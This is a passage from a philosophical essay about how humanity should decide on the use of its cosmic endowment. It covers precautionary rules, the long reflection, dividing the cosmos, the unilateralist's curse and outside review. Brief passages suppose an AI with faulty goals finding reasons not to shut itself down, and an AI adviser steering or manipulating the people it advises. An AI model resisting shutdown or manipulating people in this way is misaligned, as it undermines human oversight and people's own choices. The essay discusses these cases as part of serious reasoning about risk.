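Taleb and colleagues also recommend building barriers that keep failures local and spreading exposure across many unrelated sources. The council could divide the endowment into ten regions and try a different plan in each. If each plan has a 90% chance of success and they fail independently, the expected value stays the same, but the chance that every region fails drops to one in ten billion. However, the chance that at least one region fails is 65%, and in the harsher version each failure fills a tenth of the endowment with suffering. Someone who cannot accept any large amount of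 suffering might therefore prefer the single bet.

Dividing the endowment protects it from engineering failures better than from moral ones. If at most one of ten rival theories is true, they cannot each be 90% likely to be right. A council that is 90% sure of one theory but divides the endowment equally among it and nine rivals guarantees that most of the endowment will be used according to false theories.

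### How small a risk the council can ignore

All these rules must exclude far-fetched dangers. Jonas asks for well-grounded fears, Gardiner for realistic outcomes, and Taleb and colleagues for genuine risks. The philosopher David Resnik asks for threats that scientific arguments make plausible, and says that a threat can be plausible even if it will almost certainly not happen. A numerical cut-off is the easiest test to apply, and the council example shows how much a decision can depend on it.

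Suppose that in the harsher version the council would have to wait 50 years to become 99% sure. Humanity has a 95.1% chance of surviving that long. The chance that it survives and the council then acts on a wrong theory is 0.951 × 0.01, or about 0.95%. There is about a 4.9% chance of extinction, which has a value of 0, and about a 94.2% chance of a future with a value of 1.

| Outcomes the council ignores | Worst remaining outcome of acting now | Worst remaining outcome of waiting | Maximin's choice |
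|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| Those less likely than 0.5% | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| Those less likely than 1% | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| Those less likely than 5% | −1 | 1 | Wait |
| Those less likely than 11% | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Under plain maximin the options tie because either could end at −1, although this is ten times as likely if the council acts now. A cut-off of 1% breaks the tie in favour of waiting, and a cut-off of 0.5% restores it, even though the danger is the same in both cases. The decision therefore depends on the cut-off, and maximin provides no basis for choosing one.

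A fixed cut-off can also favour an option because humanity is likely to die out under it. A cut-off of 0.5% ranks a 50-year wait equal to acting now but a 700-year wait above it, even though the 700-year wait has an expected value of about 0.49, compared with 0.80 for acting now. After 700 years, humanity is more likely than not to have died out, so the chance that it survives and then makes the mistake is just below 0.5%.

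The result can also depend on how the council describes the outcomes. If it divides the 10% chance of failure into 25 kinds of failure, each with a 0.4% chance, every kind falls below the cut-off and acting looks perfectly safe. The council could prevent this by adding up the chances of all outcomes at least as bad as a given level, but it would still need a reason for the cut-off it chose. If it set the cut-off by weighing how bad the outcome was against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, it would be doing an expected-value calculation.

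A rule can give bad outcomes extra weight without setting a cut-off. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends versions of worst-case principles that do this, and argues that they are better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities. For example, suppose the council starts from the worst outcome, −1, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting it. Acting now is worth −1 + 2 × 0.9², or 0.62, instead of 0.80. Waiting 50 years is worth about 0.87, instead of 0.93.

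This makes waiting look better, but the longest wait worth accepting rises only from about 203 years to about 216, because a cautious council fears both a wrong theory and extinction more. In the original version, where a wrong theory and extinction both count as 0, the limit stays at 95 years.

### Precaution and the risk from AI

Lawyers and philosophers have recently applied these principles to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate against this risk. They note that treaties and courts have extended the precautionary principle from the environment to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, but under the Rio Declaration a lack of full certainty does not excuse inaction. Druzin and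 colleagues also base the duty on the right to life, partly because human rights courts could hear a case about it.

In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal said that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. These rulings suggest that a state should at least investigate a serious threat and take reasonable steps against it.

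Druzin and colleagues would go further and keep AI products off the market until their developers fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence. This would reverse the burden of proof, which they acknowledge lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to interpret precaution as reversing the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law.

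John McGinnis, a critic of such regulation, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential threat is speculative, so governments should wait to regulate until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Sunstein, whom opponents of precaution often cite, accepts large safety margins against catastrophes whose probability no one can estimate. This is a reasonable reply to the demand for proof, but it does not settle how much governments should give up for safety or answer the charge that precaution can itself do great harm.

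People could all accept a precautionary principle and still disagree about what to apply it to. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises this problem in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Dangerous systems might be technically impossible, people might ban them, their goals might be compatible with human survival, or safety measures might always work. A precautionary principle seems like a good way to bring about a ban.

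Vredenburgh doubts it, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma. Suppose regulators forbid anything with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new AI system adds 0.05%. Every system passes, but a hundred of them carry a combined risk of almost 5%. The principle may even favour each release, because each brings large benefits and adds very little risk. The limit is also likely to be vague, so no single release seems to be the one that crosses it.

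The problem is worse for dangers that build up gradually. Vredenburgh compares them to the financial crisis of 2008, when no single bank caused the collapse and the system had become fragile over decades. She would test how well whole networks of institutions withstand shocks, as central banks now do. But judging from the politics of climate change, she expects politicians to look at one decision at a time. She also objects on moral grounds to the alternative of hoping that a limited accident will build support for a ban. A regulator who kept safety rules weak for that reason would be using the victims as a mere means.

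The argument about repeated ruin is a reason to judge the series of releases as a whole, since humanity has to survive all of them. But a company that applies the principle this way controls only its own releases, and its restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. An international rule of the kind Druzin and colleagues want could limit the total risk if states could agree on the limit and enforce it.

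## The view that nothing permanent should be settled before reflection

Limits on risk could keep humanity alive, but they don't determine what it should do with the endowment. Several philosophers think humanity should settle nothing permanent until it understands that choice better. Expected-value reasoning can also favour waiting, because an open choice has option value. On the philosophers' view, though, waiting is the default, and anyone who wants to make a permanent choice has to show that people have thought enough.

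### From Bostrom's warning to a "deep reflection"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks what goal people should give a machine powerful enough to control the future. He points out that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and that people once thought it respectable to watch a prisoner being tortured to death. Permanently building today's moral convictions into such a machine would therefore risk a moral disaster on an existential scale. Bostrom is more interested in indirect goals, such as doing what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, because the machine could then do much of the moral thinking itself.

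A few years later, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that humanity should do the thinking. *How long is the long reflection?* (Stefan Torges, Forethought's *ForeWord*, 2026) describes his 2018 proposal, in which he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" spent working out what is ultimately of value.

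Ord gave the long reflection its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), where he expects it to take centuries or more. He places it after humanity has reached existential security, a low and lasting level of existential risk. At the council's yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would have about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving a 10,000-year debate. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about one in a million a year.

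By 2026 some writers expected the whole process to take much less time. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) argues that, with AI systems doing most of the intellectual work, a few years might bring more progress than people could make unaided in a thousand. Torges has the impression that some researchers seriously consider the possibility that it could take only weeks or months.

### What stays open and what would end the wait

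Ord would still let people make minor changes, and major ones that they were already very confident were good. They would hold back only from bold steps that might permanently settle large parts of the long-term future, such as sending self-copying probes to other galaxies. The restriction would apply to everyone, since a single company or government could otherwise end the reflection for everyone else.

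He would let humanity act without a complete theory of ethics, as long as people had enough confidence, before each bold step, in the broad shape of what they were aiming at. The period of reflection could therefore end gradually, with the safest steps first. For example, a council might accept a credence of 0.9 for settling one galaxy but require far more confidence before settling them all.

People might never reach that level of confidence. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of respondents supported each of the three main families of moral theory. Participants in the reflection could agree at the start on a fallback, such as a vote or a division of the endowment, to use if they still disagreed by a certain date. They could also extend the date while new arguments were changing people's minds, though this would allow a debate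 that went in circles to continue forever.

Keeping every option open is impossible, because taking some options eliminates the rest. If anyone is free to cause human extinction, someone may do so, and no one will be left to choose anything else. Ord concludes that locking in a few constraints may be the best way to minimise lock-in overall. But even a ban on extinction could be a mistake, in the unlikely event that people later discover good reasons for humanity to end. He therefore prefers commitments that are very hard, but not impossible, to undo. A constitution might require a large supermajority to lift the ban, or a long delay before the vote takes effect, so that a society could not destroy itself in a foolish moment.

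The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry reports the related objection that removing nearly all existential risk would probably take large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and changes to the human mind, the same decisions people were supposed to put off. This is a serious problem for Ord's order of events, but some routes to safety close off fewer options than others. For example, states can renegotiate a treaty that allows inspections of dangerous laboratories, but they may be unable to dismantle a world government.

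MacAskill's more recent proposal, which he calls viatopia, does not require a separate period of reflection. *Viatopia and Buy-In* quotes his definition of it as a society "on-track to achieve some near-best outcome". In a viatopia, according to Forethought's provisional list of its features, a wide range of futures stays possible, better arguments tend to win over time, and nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The last feature is another constraint of the kind Ord describes, and people could regret it if the arrangements turned out to be bad.

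### Dividing the endowment among moral views

People who cannot agree on one use of the endowment could divide it. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life and converting the rest of the reachable cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They report that Bostrom suggested something similar in *Superintelligence*. He would keep the Milky Way for life from Earth and turn almost everything else into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

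The bargain works because people who want humanity to continue need little room for it, so those who want as much value as possible lose only one galaxy in 20 billion. Baum and Owe also see it as a hedge. An AI told to maximise happiness might cover the rest of the cosmos with smiley faces that feel nothing, but life on Earth would go on.

The value of this hedge depends on the moral view. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, the hedge requires little sacrifice but makes up for almost none of the loss. The hedge is worth much more to someone who thinks that a few billion free and happy people already come close to the best possible future, or that humanity's survival matters for its own sake.

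In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests a similar deal. Current human values would govern nearby space, and AI systems that change their values in response to moral argument would decide what to do with distant space. Bentham's Bulldog argues that most people care little about remote galaxies as long as nothing too ghastly happens there, but concedes that many would be horrified if the AI systems chose to create vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

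Baum and Owe also consider dividing the cosmos into parts, each run according to a different moral view. The parts need not be equal, and nobody would have to win a worldwide argument. This protects people who mainly want their own way of life to exist somewhere, but it gives less protection to those who think another part contains something terrible. In the earlier choice between a large population of poor lives and a small population of very good ones, the council could give part of the endowment to each, but someone who thinks the first option is terrible would still see it exist.

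| Share of the endowment given to the large population | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 × 10^35 | −3 × 10^35 |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10^35 | −1.1 × 10^35 |
| 20% | 1.04 × 10^35 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.8 × 10^35 | 0.75 × 10^35 |

An even split achieves 70% of the best result on the total view. On the critical-level view, however, an empty universe is better than an even split or any other deal that gives the large population more than a fifth of the endowment. For a division to be fair, the groups would therefore have to agree on limits to what each could do with its share.

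Division also does not help with an error that every group shares. If emulations feel nothing and every slice uses them, all the slices fail. Baum and Owe admit that the boundary around Earth might fail too, and the preserved region could then be lost with the rest. The division would itself be a form of lock-in if nobody could redraw the boundaries.

One variant leaves more room for learning. Settlers who found a better use for resources partway through could leave the converted regions alone and apply the new method from there outwards. If they discovered a mistake when the settled region had reached a tenth of its final radius, it would affect only a thousandth of the final volume. The settlers at the frontier would probably have to discover the mistake themselves, though, because news from home would reach fast ships very late or never.

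### Whether reflection corrects moral error

The case for waiting assumes that reflection improves people's moral views. *For A Deep Reflection* observes that if a civilisation had settled space a few hundred years ago, it might have taken slavery with it, and if it had done so sixty years ago, it might have taken segregation. The paper also argues that people are unlikely to be reflecting exactly the right amount now, so anyone who denies that more reflection would help should probably want less. This argument is a fair reason to reflect somewhat more than people do today, but it does not show that they should reflect for centuries.

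Moral views have changed a great deal. According to Gallup, approval of marriage between black and white people in the United States rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Almost everyone who looks back on this change calls it progress, but they judge it by the new beliefs, and any lasting moral change will look like progress to people who hold the beliefs it produced.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change in views on slavery came from reflection. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. His reading for the essay horrified him, and he spent much of his life campaigning against the slave trade. Aristotle also thought hard about slavery, but he concluded that some people were slaves by nature. John Newton left the trade in 1754 but did not publish his attack on it until 1788. *The Long (Self-)Correction*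 notes that, despite the name, self-correction often comes from other people. Enslaved people who escaped, rebelled and wrote about their lives supplied much of what the philosophers had missed.

Experiments can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of time. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the second. Campus receipts showed that the share of larger food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. An hour or two of moral argument evidently changed some students' views and food purchases.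 It made their views more accurate only if eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, describes an experiment in which 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, reports the opposite result for more than 500 American voters of all parties who deliberated together over a long weekend. Their policy views moved closer together, compared with those of a control group that did not attend. The outcome of a long reflection could likewise depend on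 who took part and whom they talked to.

### Starting points, order and experience

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers moral puzzles, including the trolley problem, which asks whether it is permissible to kill one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' answers as much as they affected those of other academics. The effect was no smaller when people were made to pause and consider other versions of a case, or when they were experts on the issue in question.

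This is a problem for the council, which assumes that study will raise its chance of being right from 90% to 99%. If study made the council more confident but no more accurate, waiting 95 years would lower the expected value from 0.90 to about 0.82, because humanity would have risked extinction with no gain in accuracy.

The council could test for this by giving the same arguments to separate groups in different orders. If the groups still reached the same conclusion, the order probably did not cause it. If they disagreed, the council would learn that its confidence was too high. Torges points out that someone would still have to choose among methods of reflection and decide how to combine their results, and no method has a special claim to be the right one. Agreement across many methods would be reassuring, but it would not prove that all of them were sound.

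One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects that every step in a chain of reasoning might contain a mistake, so people who reason for too long without checking against the world will probably end up in error. The reader concludes that people should reflect while they expand into space, not before. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly suggests that moral philosophy may need to be done in a lived setting rather than in isolation. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises concerns about how a static society would affect moral progress.

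Ord's version partly answers this, since people would go on living ordinary lives and could try new ways of living on a small scale. A community might learn a lot from a century without money, marriage or ageing. But experience is an unreliable guide to some of the most important questions. Living among emulations would not show whether they are conscious, and people who had given up boredom might be poor judges of whether they had lost anything.

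### Advice from AI systems

Torges argues that AI could speed up only part of the process. He distinguishes learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides. AI systems could do a great deal of the learning very quickly. But suppose an AI told a person that, after enough reflection, she would want to fill the universe with a particular crystalline structure. Hearing this would not make her want it now. Torges thinks that only living through the change could make her want it, and that this would take something like a human lifetime.

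On this view, completing the reflection in months would mean handing decisions to systems that acted for people's imagined future selves. After thousands of years of simulated reflection, those selves might seem completely alien to the people alive now, who would have to live in the world those selves chose.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already have reason to follow the wishes of their better-informed selves. Someone about to drink from a glass has a reason to stop if she would refuse it once she knew it was poisoned. The comparison works when the person already wants to live and lacks only a fact, but the crystals appeal to nothing she wants now. If there are moral truths, she may have a reason to follow them anyway, though Torges notes that she would still have to care enough to do so.

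An AI adviser could also steer the people it was supposed to help. In one of Torges's examples, a person would become cynical if told he would become cynical, and generous if told he would become generous. Either prediction would come true if he heard it, so an AI that picked one would be choosing his character.

Experiments have found that language models can influence people's beliefs in both helpful and harmful ways. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive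 also tended to make them less accurate. Researchers can check the claims in a conspiracy theory, so they could tell that the influence in the first study was mostly good. They could not check an argument about population ethics in the same way.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests several safeguards. Professional philosophers could judge whether AI systems were better at philosophy than the best humans. People could trust the systems with larger decisions only after they had done well on smaller ones, such as running a company. They could also hand over a decision only if systems from different developers agreed on it. These tests would catch an incompetent adviser more easily than a shared bias. Systems trained on similar writing could agree for the same bad reason, and philosophers might rate the most persuasive system highest.

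### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson thinks the pause would be worse than the errors it was meant to prevent. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that many small, ordinary choices about work, families and technology push in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. In his view, stopping this for centuries would take a world government, with much more control than is needed to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

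He also doubts that such a government would ever give up control. People would get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to end it, and the reflection might go on forever.

In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one defender replies that the pause could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Another participant answers that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if people are willing to pay enough and work together. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and someone would have to decide where to draw the line. Others consider even a permanent reflection better than extinction. Hanson does not dispute that, but he would prefer an unregulated society of brain emulations, like the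 one in his book *The Age of Em*, to a permanent reflection.

His objection is strongest against a freeze on social change, which Ord does not propose. A pause on settling other stars would need less control, because it only has to control launches from Earth. Another article in *ForeWord* estimates that a country with an early lead in space could try to shut out its rivals with orbiting interceptors for about $150–390 billion. A treaty organisation might be able to afford the same equipment. But whoever controlled the equipment could use it to take the endowment for themselves, and it would not stop anyone from building an AI ruler on Earth.

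The danger of a permanent pause depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose ten blocs share power and the time has come to end the reflection. If each bloc independently has a 90% chance of recognising this, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time, but at least seven will agree about 99% of the time. A high threshold short of unanimity, as in Ord's soft commitments, therefore removes much of the risk that a small group keeps the pause going forever. It gives less protection if the blocs have all come to love the static world, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

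An expiry date would help with that, because the pause would end unless enough blocs voted to renew it. But a bloc that expected to win a scramble for space after the deadline could wait for the deadline without reflecting. To remove that incentive, the blocs would have to agree at the start, before any of them knew who would be strongest, on how to divide the endowment if they still disagreed at the end.

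## The view that no one should act on a conviction others have not checked

Reflection offers little protection against error if the people reflecting are the only judges of whether they are right. Some writers would therefore let a council believe whatever its reasoning supports, but would not let it take a step with enormous consequences until people outside the council had examined that reasoning and largely agreed with it. This rule would apply however certain the council felt.

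### A rule borrowed from cryptography

Software engineers learn not to "roll their own crypto", meaning that they shouldn't protect anything important with a code they invented themselves. An inventor who cannot see how to break his own code easily concludes that nobody can. At one large software company, an employee designed a random number generator and refused the standard advice to use an established one. The company's cryptographers gave the design to an intern who had never attacked such a system. The intern soon found a way to predict its output, and the employee gave up the design.

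Some people who write about AI safety want a similar rule for philosophy, especially for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Under this rule, people could still invent theories, but no one should build anything highly consequential on a theory until others have reviewed it extensively and agreed that it is probably sound. In Manson's three-part form, the damage is a disaster caused by a false theory, the knowledge condition is the lack of review and agreement, and the remedy is to keep the theory out of use.

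Even supporters of the rule admit the analogy is imperfect. Once an attacker can predict the next number, the inventor has no defence. A philosopher attacking a theory, however, can usually show only that it has an implication most people find absurd, and a determined defender can accept the implication. If critics told the council that its theory favoured vast numbers of lives barely worth living, the council could reply that such a future would be excellent. Some people even treat accepting such conclusions as a sign of intellectual courage. This is odd in ethics, where the feeling that a conclusion is repugnant may be some of the best evidence available.

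Engineers who give up their own code can use a standard one that has survived years of attack. Ethics has no such standard, because every well-studied theory faces serious objections. Critics of the rule ask what people should rely on instead, given that many people absorbed their moral views as children. This objection is strong for most decisions, since people have to act on some moral view. It is weaker for the endowment, which the council can leave alone for a while without adopting any theory of its best use.

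The comparison also shows how little moral theories have been tested. A code has to work even when someone is trying to break it, whereas people mostly apply moral theories to ordinary cases, where the theories tend to have the same implications. The theories conflict on questions about computer minds or the size of future populations. A theory may therefore have guided people well for centuries without being tested on hard cases like these.

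A more troubling objection is that academic philosophy may reward the wrong kind of work, in which case there is no reason to wait for its reviewers' approval. But concluding that most people are wrong takes less evidence than concluding that one's own alternative is right. An atheist can reject what most people have believed about God without claiming to know why the universe exists. Likewise, the council might have good grounds for rejecting every popular moral theory but not for staking the endowment on its own theory.

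### How far philosophers agree

A council that asked philosophers to check its theory would find them divided. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties; 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37% towards virtue ethics, which centres on good character. In metaethics, about 62% favoured moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and 26% anti-realism.

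If only one of the three moral families is correct, more than 60% of these philosophers did not support it, whichever it is. A council with a credence of 0.9 in its own theory needs some reason to think it is much better at ethics than people who study the subject for a living. It might also ask why its arguments, if they are good, have not convinced more of those people.

If ten groups are each 90% sure of a theory that contradicts the other nine, at least nine of the groups are wrong. Someone who did not know which group she would belong to would want all ten to be less confident, and would certainly not want the quickest group to settle the endowment.

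The survey does not show that virtue ethics has a 37% chance of being true. Nor does it show that every philosopher who favours a false theory has reasoned badly, since someone who leans towards a theory with a credence of 0.4 may be judging the evidence well even if the theory is false. The council needs agreement only on a plan, and people who disagree about theory can still agree on one. Consequentialists and deontologists might both reject a future full of suffering, for example.

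Disagreement is also less worrying to someone who can explain it. People often care little more about a million victims than about a thousand, so a council might discount objections that depend on this insensitivity to numbers. But nearly every side in a philosophical dispute has an explanation of why its opponents go wrong, so outsiders would have to check the explanation too.

### The unilateralist's curse

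Unchecked conviction is more dangerous when several groups can act on it, because one group can cause the harm even if all the others hold back. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they would do little harm and provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed huge areas of farmland.

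Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can take an action alone, someone will take it too often. In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of a plan, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the plan is in fact harmful and p is the chance that a given agent mistakes it for a good one, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is:

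1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the plan's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%.

Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The problem is also closely related to the optimizer's curse, but here the estimates come from different agents rather than from one agent comparing several options.

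Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The simplest way to do this is to share evidence and arguments, which may end the disagreement. But sharing takes time, the people involved may not know about one another, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a deadly virus.

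An agent that cannot consult the others can correct its own estimate by asking how good the plan would probably be if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the effect for plans whose true values average zero and are spread as widely as the errors in the agents' estimates. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two agents should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, and an agent would also have to guess how many others there were.

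The remaining approach is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. A majority vote is better because it does not depend on one person's judgement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources, and they did so until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where they settled on safety guidelines. Where a vote is impossible, each agent can try to predict the result and act on it.

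Someone still has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who thought the action unwise and so never acquired the means to take it. In a vote among groups with probes ready to launch, for instance, those who opposed settling space might have no representative. Including everyone the action would affect may be fairer, but nearly everyone affected by the use of the endowment has yet to be born.

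### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose ten groups can each settle the endowment, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one. If any group can act alone, there is a 40% chance that the harmful plan goes ahead. If six must agree, the chance falls to about 3 in a million. Both figures assume that the groups' errors are independent.

Groups that read the same books and trust the same experts will not make independent errors. Suppose each group still has a 5% chance of error, but one percentage point of this comes from a flawed argument that would mislead all ten at once. The chance that at least six approve the harmful plan is then about 1%, more than 3,000 times higher than if their errors were independent.

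| Groups that must approve | Harmful plan goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful plan goes ahead, some errors shared | Good plan is blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 40% | 34% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| At least 6 of 10 | 3 in a million | 1% | 6 in 100,000 |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1% | 40% |

The last column assumes that each group also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, so requiring all ten to approve would block one 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. When the groups share some of their errors, unanimity offers almost no more protection against a harmful plan than a majority of six. If they shared all their errors, the risk would be 5% under every rule, and consulting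 the other nine groups would not reduce it.

Shared errors also affect what a group should conclude when the others disagree with it. Suppose a plan is as likely to be good as bad, and each of the ten groups judges such plans correctly 95% of the time. One group approves and nine refuse. If they judged independently, the odds that the plan is bad are 19^8 to 1, or about 17 billion to 1. The lone group should then give up the plan, even if it cannot find the flaw in its argument. But if the other nine all took their opinion from one adviser who is right 95% of the time, their refusals count as one, and the odds are even.

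A reader of the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people follow the same religion and take their views on some topic from the same guru. An action the guru approves of seems to have broad support, even if the other 10%, who follow many different gurus, all agree that he is wrong. The reader suggests that people should form their own views independently but rely on many views when choosing important actions. A council that wanted a real check would therefore collect the reviewers' verdicts before they talk to one another, and look for reviewers from traditions that had little contact with its own.

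### Why a drastic act can feel justified

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people have particular reason to distrust themselves when they feel justified in doing something drastic. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they would use power for everyone's good, but to use it for themselves once they had it. If so, the feeling that it would be right to seize power is weak evidence that it would be, because people would feel much the same way even if it were wrong. Yudkowsky compares this to running a program on "corrupted hardware", because a person checks her reasoning with the same brain that produced the error.

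*Ethical Injunctions*, which he published a few days later, turns this into a rule. A person should never murder an innocent person who has helped her, even if it seems right, because she is far more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception.

This argument depends partly on how rare the exceptions are. Suppose a person considers a drastic act on 10,000 occasions, and the act is justified on only 10. She recognises all 10, but also wrongly feels justified on 2% of the others, or about 200 occasions. Her judgement is right about 98% of the time, yet when she feels that a drastic act is justified, she is right only about one time in twenty. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But even an intelligent and honest person could have this error rate, and so could the council.

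Yudkowsky argues that if someone allows for the bias and redoes the calculation, the second calculation may be corrupt too. He imagines programmers giving an AI with unfinished goals a rule to shut itself down if it ever decides that deceiving them is right. The shutdown has to be automatic, since an AI with faulty goals would probably find a reason not to shut down. A council might similarly require outside approval before any permanent step, and leave itself no power to waive the requirement when its members felt especially sure.

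Yudkowsky does not treat such rules as absolute. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman had discovered them and agreed to let them stay on board, and they decided not to warn him. Eighteen people died. Germany would probably not have built a bomb anyway, but Yudkowsky cannot bring himself to criticise the saboteurs. He also regards the argument for the rules as consequentialist, because people with unreliable judgement get better results by following them. He would not impose the same rule on AI systems that made well-calibrated estimates and were not prone to being corrupted by power.

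His argument applies most directly to a council whose members would rule the settled galaxies. It gives less reason to distrust a council that would gain nothing from its plan, though such a council could still be mistaken in ordinary ways. Outsiders would lose power if the council gained it, so although they have the same kind of brain, their bias would tend to push the other way. They might reject some good plans, but they would be much less likely than the council to overlook a selfish motive behind a plan.

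### Asking the public as well as the experts

Expert review can make a theory more accurate, but it does not give anyone the right to impose that theory. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers who study existential risk have relied too heavily on one set of values. People who hold these values want as much well-being as possible, expect enhanced or digital beings to have better lives than ours, and give enormous weight to the distant future. Cremer and Kemp think few people share this combination of views, and that giving a tiny minority special influence over what happens to humanity is very risky.

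They acknowledge that an unusual view can be right. But they argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, and every theory sometimes recommends things that strike people as wrong, it matters which risks a much wider range of people would be willing to take. They want democratic deliberation about this, and they question Ord's hope that a safe humanity will have time to think by asking who "we" are. They argue that people cannot protect humanity's potential without first deciding, to some extent, which futures are worth having. For example, someone who wants to overcome the limits of human biology may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else may see it as a protection.

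Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments do when they believe that survival is at stake. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led it to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. These cases suggest that a council should not be allowed to exempt itself from outside control on the grounds that the stakes are too high, though they do not show that emergency powers always backfire.

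Public approval would make the council's decision more legitimate, but voters might care little about galaxies they will never see. A public vote could also improve accuracy in a way that expert review might not. Farmers, nurses and monks probably know less moral philosophy than ten professors from the same university, but they are less likely to share a mistake learned from the same source.

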